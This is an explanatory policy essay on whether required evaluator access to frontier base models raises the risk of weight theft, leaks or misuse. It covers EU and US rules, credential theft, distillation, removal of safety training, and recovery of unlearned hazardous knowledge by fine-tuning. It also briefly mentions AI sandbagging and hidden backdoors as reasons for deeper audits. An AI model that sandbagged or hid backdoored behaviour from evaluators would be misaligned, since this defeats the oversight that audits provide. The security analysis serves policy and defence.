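# Would regulated access to base models help malicious actors steal or leak them?

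## Base models, weights and what regulated access means

Regulators and researchers increasingly want people outside an AI company to examine its most capable models more closely than a paying customer can. These outsiders may test a version with the safety filters off, or study the numbers inside the model. *Required access* means that a law or a regulator obliges the developer to give outsiders this access. The security objection is that every added person, password and copy is another way for the model to be stolen or leaked. Required access enlarges the *attack surface*, meaning all the people, accounts, machines and connections through which an intruder could reach the model. The seriousness of the added risk depends on what the outsiders receive and who would have had it anyway.

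### Weights, base models and assistants

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program splits incoming text into small pieces called tokens, turns those into lists of numbers, and combines the lists with the weights through many layers of arithmetic. This produces a score for every token that could come next. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

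Training is the slow, expensive process of adjusting the weights until those scores are good. Afterwards, the file holds most of what the developer paid for. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a disk that anyone can buy. Running a model that size takes powerful hardware, but an intruder can rent it. Anyone who has the file can run or change the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

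Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces the *base model*. It contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering. It also hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and usually adds classifiers, separate programs that inspect prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. The released assistant therefore has some safeguards in its weights and some outside them.

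A *helpful-only* model has been trained to follow instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe it as a version "without harmlessness training". It is probably the most convenient version for a person with bad intentions and little skill, because it answers like an assistant and refuses nothing, while a base model takes more work to prompt.

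These differences matter much less to someone who has the model's weights, and can therefore retrain it, than to someone who can only send it prompts. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that stripping the safety training from an *open-weight model* (one whose weights anyone may download) sometimes takes only minutes. A thief who steals an assistant's weights is therefore not much worse off than one who steals the base model's. But a stolen password to the helpful-only version is far more useful to a criminal than one to the public product.

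A *third-party evaluator*, an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models, typically wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Evaluators want the less filtered versions because a refusal doesn't answer that question. The model may lack the ability, or it may have it but refuse to use it, and a later user may find a *jailbreak* (a way of prompting that gets round the refusals). Charnock and colleagues call it a false negative when a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Testing the model with and without its safeguards also shows how much of its apparent safety depends on them.

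Some evaluators want access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) likens output-only testing to doing biology with the naked eye. The comparison seems fair for tendencies a model might conceal, such as *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on a test). It is less persuasive for testing whether a model can do a given task, because evaluators can learn much of that from an unfiltered version and a good set of prompts.

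### Three levels of access

Access to a model is usually described as *black-box*, *grey-box* or *white-box*. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds a view of some of the model's internals or a limited ability to adjust them, and white-box access gives full access to the model. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these categories with how much information and time the evaluator gets. *Log-probabilities* are the likelihoods the model assigns to possible next tokens. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and *gradients* measure how a small change in one number would alter the result. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, and a *loss function* is the formula that such training tries to minimise.

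| Level | What the evaluator can reach | A task that the level below does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box, minimal information) | Prompts and outputs before release, including helpful-only versions, versions saved during training and the model's written reasoning; a switch for the filters | Measuring, before the public has the model, what it can do when nothing stops it from answering (impossible with no pre-release access) |
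| AL2 (grey-box, substantial information) | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Fine-tuning the model on specialist examples to see whether a dormant ability surfaces |
| AL3 (white-box, comprehensive information) | All of AL2, plus full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and direct access to the filters | Altering the model's internal states as it works, to expose behaviour that no prompt brings out |

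The boundaries between the levels are slightly unclear. The paper's general taxonomy puts some viewing of activations under grey-box access, but its list for AL2 leaves activations out. Charnock and colleagues present the levels as descriptive and expect to revise them. They judge that developers could provide AL2 today, and report that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Their AL1 includes at least 20 business days of access, but the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

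Even AL3 access does not require giving anyone a copy of the weights. An evaluator can work on activations and gradients through a controlled service, or at the developer's offices, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This is called *structured access*. It allows an evaluator to have white-box access without having the weights file, a distinction that matters for theft and that people easily miss.

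The other feature is that AL1, the shallowest level of access, already includes the helpful-only model with its filters off. An evaluator using this *unfiltered interface* can't see the model's internals, but a criminal wouldn't need to see them to get the model's help with an attack. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version in this way. The depth of access indicates how much an evaluator can learn about the model, but it is only a loose guide to how much harm a stolen login could do.

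### What the law requires

The firmest duty in force to provide access comes from the EU's AI Act, which regulates general-purpose AI models (those that can serve many different tasks) and puts heavier duties on the most capable of them, those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, to evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It may also demand access through an *API* (a connection that lets one program use another remotely) or other technical means, "including source code", and fine a developer who fails to provide it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*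 (2025), enforcement of this kind was to begin on 2 August 2026.

Article 92 does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026 and now in force, explicitly allows requests for access to the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state during use. The access requested may extend to every level that the developer's own employees have. The regulation does not mention base models separately, but a power this broad would seem to cover them.

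"Access to model weights" could mean sending a copy to Brussels or hosting a supervised session on the developer's premises, because the Commission must specify the technical means and conditions in each decision. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede it. Developers' security staff will probably look most closely at the clause that lets the Commission require a developer to disable logging that could track the Commission's access. The purpose is sensible, since a company that can read the examiner's questions can prepare for them, but companies also use logs to notice when someone has taken over an account.

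The Act binds the people who receive the material. *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets authorities request only strictly necessary data and requires them to protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where a confidentiality arrangement exists. The implementing regulation adds a check of outside experts' security protocols before their appointment and lets the Commission dismiss experts who fail to keep information confidential. These duties specify the result required but set no technical standard for storing a frontier model's weights.

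The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is a voluntary instrument that accompanies the Act. Developers may sign it to demonstrate compliance or show compliance by other means, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version "with the fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only model. Signatories can choose to provide this access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights.

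Before release, the signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory genuinely searches and finds nobody suitable. The appendices, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, entitle evaluators to "adequate access", including activations, gradients and the least-protected version of the model where appropriate. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, uses the phrase "sufficient technical access". Neither phrase specifies how deep the access must go. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum a signatory must give, but this interpretation is not official.

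The same appendices require evaluators to have information security protocols and agree to protect confidential information. Developers must weigh the security risk of deeper access and take suitable measures, including background checks on staff and contractors who could read or alter unreleased weights. But a signatory may not store or analyse pre-release evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission, a restriction similar to but weaker than the Commission's logging clause.

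A US Senate bill would go further than the Code and require some developers to give weights to a government department on request. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill provides for classified testing but, unlike Article 78, sets no rules on how the department must store the weights or when it must delete them. It is still a proposal, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* page gives its latest action as referral to a Senate committee on 29 September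 2025, the day it was introduced.

Much of the outside testing happens without such a duty. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how the safeguards work. The US administration also reviews models before release. MacCarthy describes this review as secretive and says it is voluntary in name only, because a company that declines may face export controls or other intervention. If he is right, the distinction between voluntary and required access is less clear in practice than in the statutes.

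### Compared with what?

Whether required access would help thieves, or speed them up, depends on what it is compared with, and much of the disagreement comes from people making different comparisons.

One baseline is no outside access, where only the developer's own staff can access the unreleased or unfiltered model. Compared with this baseline, required access almost inevitably adds some risk because it adds people and connections, so the argument is about how much risk it adds.

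A second baseline is the voluntary access that developers already grant. Measured against it, a law adds only the risk from what it changes, perhaps by requiring more evaluators, deeper access, less logging, or a recipient whom the developer would not have picked. It might even reduce the risk if it brings security conditions that informal arrangements lacked. To use invented figures, suppose a developer that admits nobody has a 5% chance of losing a model in a given year, and the evaluators it admits by choice raise that to 6%. A law that merely makes this arrangement compulsory adds no risk. A law that also requires the developer to send a copy to a ministry might raise the chance to 7%. An opponent could correctly call that two percentage points of added risk compared with no access, and a defender could correctly call it one compared with voluntary access.

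Once a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can no longer steal or leak them, though the model can still do harm. Under the Code that Samwald and colleagues wrote, a signatory's duty to secure a model ends when it publishes the weights, and the duty does not apply to a model less capable than one that is already downloadable. MacCarthy reports that Meta planned to publish the weights of a model called Muse Spark 1.2. For a model like that, required access creates a theft risk only between the day outsiders get access and the day of publication. Developers elsewhere also keep publishing open-weight base models, so the harm from the theft of a closed model depends partly on how much sooner it gives an attacker a model of that quality.

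### What an attacker can gain

An attacker who is an evaluator, or who gains access through one, can copy the model, use it, or build an imitation of it.

A copy of a model is a copy of its weights file. A *leak* is when someone allowed to hold the file releases it, and *theft* is when someone without that permission takes it. In both cases the developer cannot recall the copy, and whoever holds it can run the model indefinitely, remove its refusals and pass it on.

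*Unauthorised use* means running the model without permission and without obtaining the weights file, for instance through an evaluator's login. It lasts until somebody notices and closes the account, which may be long enough to do damage if the login gives access to a helpful-only version.

An attacker can make an imitation through *distillation*, which means collecting a large number of the model's outputs and training another model on them until it acquires much of the same ability. The imitation is permanent, like a copy, but normally less capable than the original. An attacker may be able to build one using an ordinary customer account. Charnock and colleagues add that grey-box and white-box access could help an intruder work out parts of the model's design and, in the worst case, recover some of its weights.

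Evaluators also collect notes on how a model's safeguards fail. These notes would also help an attacker, but only to bypass the filters, not to obtain the model.

The risks depend on the legal instrument. A developer that complies with the Code by giving access through an API creates new opportunities for unauthorised use and imitation, but no new copy of the weights. The Senate bill would let a department demand the weights file. Under the EU's implementing regulation, access could take either form, depending on what the Commission specifies in each decision.

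## The case that required access makes theft more likely

People who want more outside scrutiny of AI make the security objection about as clearly as the companies do. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) list what outside examiners need, including the base model, the ability to fine-tune it and, for some questions, access to its internals. But they warn that wider access can raise the risk of "unintentional and irreversible model proliferation". This can happen if someone leaks or steals the model, or if details of its size and training spread and help others build a similar one.

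*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the risks of general-purpose AI for people who write safety standards. Its entry on leaked weights describes a developer that shares the weights with a chosen group, such as researchers at institutions, and a member of the group who passes them on without permission. According to the entry, the risk can grow as more people gain access, and the source of a leak becomes harder to identify. The entry does not estimate how often such leaks happen, and the catalogue does not claim that all its entries are equally likely.

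The objection is hard to dismiss because more rigorous tests often need access closer to what a thief would have. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, quotes a comment in which the Alignment Research Center, a research group, argues that auditors should be able to simulate the access a malicious actor would gain by stealing a model's architecture and parameters. That is a good reason to give auditors deep access, but an intruder who takes over an auditor's account then gets much of what the theft would have provided, for as long as the access lasts.

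### Security reasons and trade-secret reasons

Companies' objections mix a worry that criminals or foreign states will obtain a model with a worry that competitors will learn how it was built. The two overlap because a weights file is both dangerous and a trade secret. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether a company would still object if nobody could ever hack, bribe or trick the recipient. If it would, the remaining objection is to the recipient itself seeing the material, which is not a security concern.

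CCIA Europe (2024), the European arm of a trade association for technology companies, said a draft of the EU Code would jeopardise trade secrets and introduce measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". When Google signed the final Code, it said it was still concerned about requirements that expose trade secrets.

The trade association CCIA Europe responded to the draft of the EU's implementing regulation in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). Its best security argument is against the Commission's power to have a developer's logging disabled, which the adopted text keeps. CCIA Europe says developers need these logs to document access and monitor security, and that the AI Act itself obliges them to protect models with systemic risk. It would rather leave the logs running and keep the examiner's work secret through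 confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments.

CCIA Europe also complained that the draft only required the Commission to "take into account" whether an outside expert had security protocols. It wanted the protocols to be mandatory and verified by the Commission, and it wanted experts to have to delete material when their contracts ended. The adopted regulation's check of experts' protocols before appointment seems to address part of the complaint.

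Some of the other objections are mainly commercial. Under a heading about model security, CCIA Europe opposes giving the Commission every level of access that employees have, arguing that access beyond an API risks exposing "extremely sensitive proprietary information and trade secrets". That would worry a company even if the Commission's computers were perfectly secure. CCIA Europe also dislikes letting one expert examine several competing developers, partly because secrets could pass between them.

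The response cites no case in which an evaluator or regulator lost a model. It allows for some outside access, but proposes an API as the preferred method and model access only as a last resort.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects to "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. It contrasts this with the existing practice of admitting selected assessors under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. This security argument is reasonable, but the same submission also asks the Code's drafters to replace detailed rules on how developers protect their stored weights with more flexible ones.

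It is hard to know how much of the companies' reluctance is about security. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) attributes many developers' hesitation over deep access to the tension between access and system security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, say developers restrict access out of security concerns, but include leakage of intellectual property among those concerns. Their work for RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew on three workshops and 39 experts, and had Google's support. The security argument could be right whatever the companies' motives, so it is worth examining step by step.

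### Risks that need no copy of the weights

Every outsider who can reach a model, even only through an interface, adds at least one *credential*, such as a password or a digital token that proves an account's identity. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials as a risk with every kind of access. In their example, Google's security researchers reported in August 2025 that intruders had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and had used them to take large volumes of customer data. The intruders did not take a model, but the case is relevant because they got in through a supplier that the companies trusted.

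An intruder can also choose whom to attack. If a developer has excellent security and one of its evaluators is a small organisation with a part-time IT manager, the evaluator is the obvious place to start. If the evaluator uses the model through an interface, its weak security makes it easier for an intruder to use the model too, but the weights remain behind the developer's defences. To steal them, the intruder would still have to get from the evaluator's account into deeper systems. Hurel and colleagues think this is possible, and warn that seemingly low-risk access can help with a more serious attack.

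Access may then outlast the work it was for. If nobody closes a contractor's account after an evaluation, a password stolen a year later still works. Hurel and colleagues call this *access persistence*. Their example is a folder of material about training Anthropic's models that a contractor had left open to anyone, which illustrates careless storage better than forgotten access, but forgotten accounts are a familiar problem in large organisations. Copies can persist too, and that is harder to fix, because a developer can close an evaluator's account itself but cannot easily check that a ministry has deleted every backup of a file.

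The weakest part of the argument seems to be that a law lets attackers know such access exists. An intruder who reads the EU Code learns that evaluators should receive versions of a model with few safeguards, and the Senate bill names the department that could demand the weights. Critics make a similar complaint about the wiretap systems that telephone companies must build for the police. But everybody already knows that the developers hold the weights, and evaluators advertise their work. Hurel and colleagues name Apollo Research, METR and Irregular as outside evaluators, so an attacker hardly needs a statute to find them. The publicity matters more if a law creates a holder that nobody would otherwise have suspected, or a single office with access to several companies' models.

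A base model's lack of refusals matters mainly when a thief steals a login, because a thief who has the weights can strip out an assistant model's refusals anyway. Someone with only a login can't do that unless the account allows fine-tuning.

Required access can spread knowledge as well as models. The US Senate bill, for example, covers a model's code, training data and architecture in addition to its weights. Hurel and colleagues call building a similar model from such knowledge *capability reconstruction*, and they rate access to training data as a high risk for it. A thief would still need the computing power and skilled staff to train the model, so the danger comes mostly from states and large competitors.

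### Risks that depend on a copy

When a developer shares weights, each recipient becomes another place from which someone can take the whole model. An attacker could go through the recipient's machines, backups, administrators or cloud provider, none of which the developer controls. Breaching the least secure recipient would be enough to get the full model, not just a login.

If the file then appears on the internet, the developer cannot tell from it whose copy leaked, because all the copies are identical. With one recipient there are two suspects, the recipient and the developer itself, and with twenty recipients there are twenty-one. Gipiškis and colleagues describe this tracing problem. It weakens deterrence, because someone tempted to leak may expect never to be caught, and it delays repair, because nobody knows whose systems to fix. An interface normally avoids the problem by recording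 what each account does. If the Commission uses its power to have that logging disabled, some of the problem returns even though no copy has left the developer.

The most serious difference is that a developer cannot withdraw a leaked copy, a problem that Gipiškis and colleagues call "non-decommissionability". This undercuts one purpose of the evaluations. Anderljung and colleagues want outside scrutiny to inform decisions about a released model, including whether to recall it, but once somebody leaks the weights, a recall cannot contain a dangerous ability that an evaluator has found.

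With an interface, the developer can revoke a stolen login, although the intruder keeps whatever the model has already written.

Hurel and colleagues broadly follow this division in their ratings. They rate permission to read a model's internals, including its weights, as a high risk for model theft, and permission to send queries as a medium risk, because someone could use the answers to train an imitation. They describe the ratings as indicative, and they did not study access by government regulators, the kind a law is most likely to require.

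### The arithmetic of more holders

Suppose that *n* organisations each hold a copy, and that each has the same probability *p* of losing it to a thief or leaker in a given year. Suppose also that the losses are independent, meaning that a loss by one holder makes a loss by another neither more nor less likely. Each holder keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − *p*. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one loses it is therefore

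1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

If the holders have different probabilities, the calculation multiplies their separate chances of staying safe and subtracts the result from 1.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a model in a given year, and a law requires it to send copies to five holders that each have a 2% chance of losing theirs. The chance that all six keep the model safe is 0.90 × 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.814, so the chance of at least one loss is about 18.6%. The five holders together nearly double the risk, even though each is only a fifth as likely as the developer to lose the model.

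The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes them one at a time, and all its figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance in a year that someone steals or leaks the weights |
|---|---|
| Developer alone, at 10% | 10.0% |
| Developer plus five holders of copies, at 2% each | 18.6% |
| As above, but one of the five is at 15% | 29.4% |
| Five holders at 2% each, all exposed to the same single failure and to nothing else | 11.8% |
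| Five holders at a yearly rate of 2%, with copies for one month only | 10.8% |
| Five evaluators using an interface, each with a 2% chance of losing a login; one stolen login in 50 leads to the weights | 10.2% |

Differences in security between holders matter most. A single careless recipient adds more risk than the other four combined. The total risk is at least as high as the risk from the least secure holder, and the other holders add to it.

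Holders that share a weakness can add less risk than holders that fail independently. Suppose the five holders all store their copies with the same cloud company, and a breach of that company is the only way any of them could lose the model. Then either all five lose it or none do, so together they add roughly the risk of one holder. If the developer's own risk came from the same breach, they would add none. Sharing a supplier helps only if the supplier is secure, because a poor one would raise every holder's probability of losing the model. An evaluator who works for several developers similarly concentrates risk, since one break-in could expose several companies' models.

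The added risk also depends heavily on how long holders keep their copies. Charnock and colleagues' minimum of 20 business days is about a month, and a holder who deletes the copy after a month contributes about a twelfth of a year's risk. In the example, this reduces the increase from 8.6 percentage points to 0.8. If every holder forgets to delete the copy, the increase is 8.6 points again, so retention time deserves at least as much attention as the number of recipients.

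When access creates no new copy of the weights, the risk of theft and the risk of unauthorised use must be calculated separately. The interface in the table raises the chance that someone steals the weights by only 0.2 percentage points. The chance that an intruder obtains at least one evaluator's login is still 9.6%, the same as the chance that at least one of five copy-holders would lose a copy. Opponents of access exaggerate if they quote 9.6% as the risk of theft, but defenders who quote only the 0.2-point increase leave out unauthorised use.

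Another limitation of the formula favours the objection. It treats *p* as a fixed property of each organisation, but intruders respond to what an organisation holds. A small evaluator may have had few break-ins because it had nothing worth stealing, so its record would be a poor guide to its safety once it held the weights of a leading model. There are also no reliable figures to put into the formula. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents, and their own ratings are high, medium and low instead of probabilities. The formula is therefore useful for identifying which features of an arrangement matter, but not for estimating the real risk.

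### What a mandate adds to voluntary sharing

Most of these risks also exist when a developer shares a model by choice, but under a mandate the developer may no longer be able to refuse a recipient it considers insecure. A company that visits an evaluator and finds passwords on sticky notes can decline a voluntary arrangement. CCIA Europe complained that the draft EU regulation gave developers no formal way to object to an independent expert. It gave expertise and neutrality as examples of proper grounds for objecting, and did not mention poor security there.

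The rules differ in how much they limit a developer's choice of who gets access. A signatory of the EU Code still finds its own evaluators before release, within limits on who qualifies. Under the AI Act, the Commission appoints its own experts, and the Senate bill would make the Department of Energy the only recipient.

Anderljung and colleagues have a serious reason for taking some of this choice away from developers. A company that controls access can block scrutiny, and it could refuse a critical evaluator as easily as an insecure one. Outsiders may find it hard to tell why it refused, because a company can always cite security. Letting developers choose also doesn't guarantee safety. Meta approved the researchers who received its LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights still ended up on a public file-sharing network.

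A law can also set conditions that a voluntary arrangement might lack. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments mandate secure and sufficient access, with accreditation or vetting that considers whether an examiner can be trusted not to leak dangerous information. Hurel and colleagues propose a compulsory assessment of an evaluator's security before access begins, and credentials that expire automatically. Such rules could exclude a careless evaluator that a developer in a hurry would have accepted. In the formula's terms, a mandate that increased *n* but lowered *p* could reduce the total risk.

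This works only if somebody checks the conditions and can deny the weights to a holder that fails them. That is fairly easy to arrange for private evaluators but harder when the holder is the government, because the body that demands the weights may also decide whether its own security is good enough.

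## The cases that access is not the main danger

Many supporters of outside scrutiny accept that access adds some risk, but think the risk is small and the benefits of scrutiny outweigh it. Other writers think that criminals and foreign states will get powerful models regardless of the rules, so restricting access mainly hampers honest people. The first argument relies on safeguards to prevent theft and leaks, so it is hard to combine with the view that no safeguard will work.

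### A small risk that scrutiny repays

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument for deeper access. A black-box auditor can only try prompts, and only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but can't prove that there are no others. Prompting is especially likely to miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some rare trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

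Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Using prompts alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a second program to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If its predictions are no better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence, although they admit these methods are still imperfect.

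An auditor who tests a finished product through prompts also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it, but a thief who copies the weights gets the model without them. A good result on the product therefore reveals little about what the stolen model could do. Letting auditors prompt the model with the filters off would solve most of this problem, so the problem is a better argument for unfiltered access than for showing anyone the weights.

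To limit the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues would have auditors use structured access or a secure room at the developer's offices. They say these measures, with legal penalties, can reduce the risk to "a level comparable to ones posed by common existing practices". They have no measurements to support this and rely on comparisons with fields such as financial auditing. Apollo Research employed three of the authors. Its summary of the paper, also called *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), describes companies' fear of theft as "serious and important" but says comparable industries have solved similar problems.

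Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer's own employees may spread unwritten know-how to competitors more readily than auditors do. AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers, who take a great deal of this know-how with them when they change jobs. This seems right, but it doesn't show whether employees or auditors are more likely to lose a weights file. Auditors also add to the risk from employees rather than replacing it.

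Casper and colleagues concede that they are unsure whether a developer could make outside auditors follow security rules as reliably as employees do, unless some outside legal structure backed the rules. This is another reason to think that a law with security conditions could be safer than voluntary access.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular outside audits of the leading AI companies, similar in some ways to financial audits. Auditors would check both how a company's models behave and how well the company protects them from theft. An auditor who finds a security weakness can make theft less likely, a benefit that the security objection leaves out.

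The invented figures from the previous section show how large the benefit would have to be. A developer with a 10% yearly chance of losing its weights had a 10.2% chance once five evaluators used an interface. If the audit prompted repairs that cut the developer's own chance to 9.5%, the total would be about 9.7%, which is lower than it was without the access. The risk from copies would be much harder to offset. If five outside holders each had a 2% chance of losing their copy, the developer would have to cut its own chance from 10% to below 0.5% to bring the total back to 10%.

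However, much of this benefit doesn't require access to the model. A security tester can look for weak passwords and badly configured servers without sending the model a prompt. An opponent of required access could accept compulsory security audits and still object to giving anyone a helpful-only version of the model.

The best evidence that scrutinizing the model itself helps comes from government testing. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers fixed before release. But as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and grey-box and white-box access were very limited. The known benefits therefore come mostly from fairly shallow access. Few thefts through deeper access are known, but that isn't very reassuring, because so few people have had such access.

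Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, ranked by how little the auditor has to take on trust. They recommend the lowest level, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally. The second is a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also want continuing checks instead of a single test before release, because companies keep changing their systems. This makes sense for safety, but better auditing tends to require deeper and longer access, and both add to the risk of theft. Repeated white-box testing could add more risk than automated monitoring of a model's public behaviour, which would add little.

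The advocates have interests too. Several of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably get some of the work.

### Giving outside researchers what employees have

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, observe that outsiders can struggle to get enough access to closed models for important safety research. Nardo (2026), in the LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties*, goes further and argues that outside safety researchers should have roughly the same models as developers' employees, mainly so that they can use the models to do their research rather than to test them.

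Nardo guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and expects the lag to matter more as AI speeds up research. Nardo cites one projection in which the best internal model in February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, and a model three months older only ninefold. These figures are highly speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap for outsiders, who will mostly do other kinds of work.

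The possible recipients include METR, the UK institute, academic laboratories, forecasters and grant-makers, though Nardo says three to five organisations might account for most of the value. Research access would probably involve more people than an evaluation, and it would last as long as their research rather than just a month. They wouldn't need a copy of the weights. Nardo doubts that researchers will often need versions with fewer safeguards, but some people who replied to the post said the safeguards were already blocking their work.

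In one of the replies, a commenter thinks that if far fewer outsiders than employees have access, perhaps a fifth as many, a developer could arrange things so that the actual risk hardly rises. The commenter also expects companies to rely less on trusting their staff over time, and to build systems that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's level of access. Those systems would make it less risky to admit outsiders too.

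As an invented example, suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a model each year, and half of that risk comes from its own staff. If the outsiders given access are a fifth as numerous as the staff and just as risky per person, they add about one percentage point. Whether that is "much" is a matter of judgement. But this estimate assumes that the outsiders' systems are as secure as the developer's, and another commenter points out that special access would make an organisation a target for hackers and spies.

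*Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, another short post, is more cautious. It argues that developers should limit some kinds of access because these would amount to leaking the weights, but that giving limited access to a moderate number of researchers "seems very consistent with keeping control of the model". It also suggests that developers may hold back partly because they don't want headlines about researchers getting their models to do frightening things. This is plausible, and would explain some reluctance even where the security risk is small.

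### What a fix is worth after a theft

Supporters of access often argue that finding a flaw early reduces the harm if the model is later stolen or leaked. This is sometimes true, depending on what the developer does about the flaw.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The developer might add another filter or train the model to refuse. Either measure would help against an ordinary customer or someone with a stolen customer login, but a thief with the weights can remove both.

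A more ambitious fix is to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, which researchers call *unlearning*. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested whether hazardous biological knowledge could be recovered after unlearning, using five attacks that worked through the model's inputs and six that tampered with the model itself. Every unlearning method failed against at least one attack, and fine-tuning was especially good at recovering the knowledge. A thief with the weights can fine-tune freely. This result is also a good reason to let evaluators fine-tune, because otherwise they may conclude that the knowledge is gone when it is only hidden.

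The fixes that still work after a theft are mostly ones that the thief can't undo by altering the file. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability before release can keep the weights on fewer machines, or leave the relevant material out of the next model's training data so that a thief would have to supply it. If an evaluator finds that a model is good at breaking into a widely used program, the program's maker can make a repair that works against anyone who has the model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend more of this kind of preparation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion.

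Scrutiny can reduce the harm from a theft, but mainly if people have time to act on the findings before it happens. If the evaluator's own access causes the leak, there may not be time.

### The argument that models will escape anyway

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, gives the other reply in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against proposals to license the developers of powerful models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe, because people can always use a computer, a pen or a model for harm. He therefore thinks the only way to prevent misuse is to stop people from using the model directly and give them a narrow, controlled service instead.

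People with the full model can do far more than people who can only use it through a service. They can fine-tune it, study its insides and use it to build better models. If AI becomes very powerful, anyone who wants money or power will want the full version. Howard thinks they'll get it, because the weights are "just a bunch of numbers" that people can copy for free, and experienced criminals know how to use blackmail and bribery. Richer organisations can train their own, which he estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million. Others will seek jobs at the companies that have the models, or in the government departments that regulate them.

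Howard thinks the result is a world of "haves" and "have-nots", in which people who obey the rules go without the models while large companies, governments, organised crime and anyone who can persuade a friend to hand over a copy have them. He would prefer open models and regulation of harmful uses, so that the many people who want to defend against attacks have tools as good as the attackers'.

Howard was writing about licensing and open release, not evaluators. His argument is awkward for supporters of required access because, by his reasoning, giving the full model to a few approved examiners would only add them to the haves. His account of how models leak also supports part of the security objection. If people inside companies and ministries are open to bribery, a law that sends the weights to a ministry gives a briber more people to approach. Howard can dismiss this added risk only if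 he thinks the models are almost certain to leak anyway.

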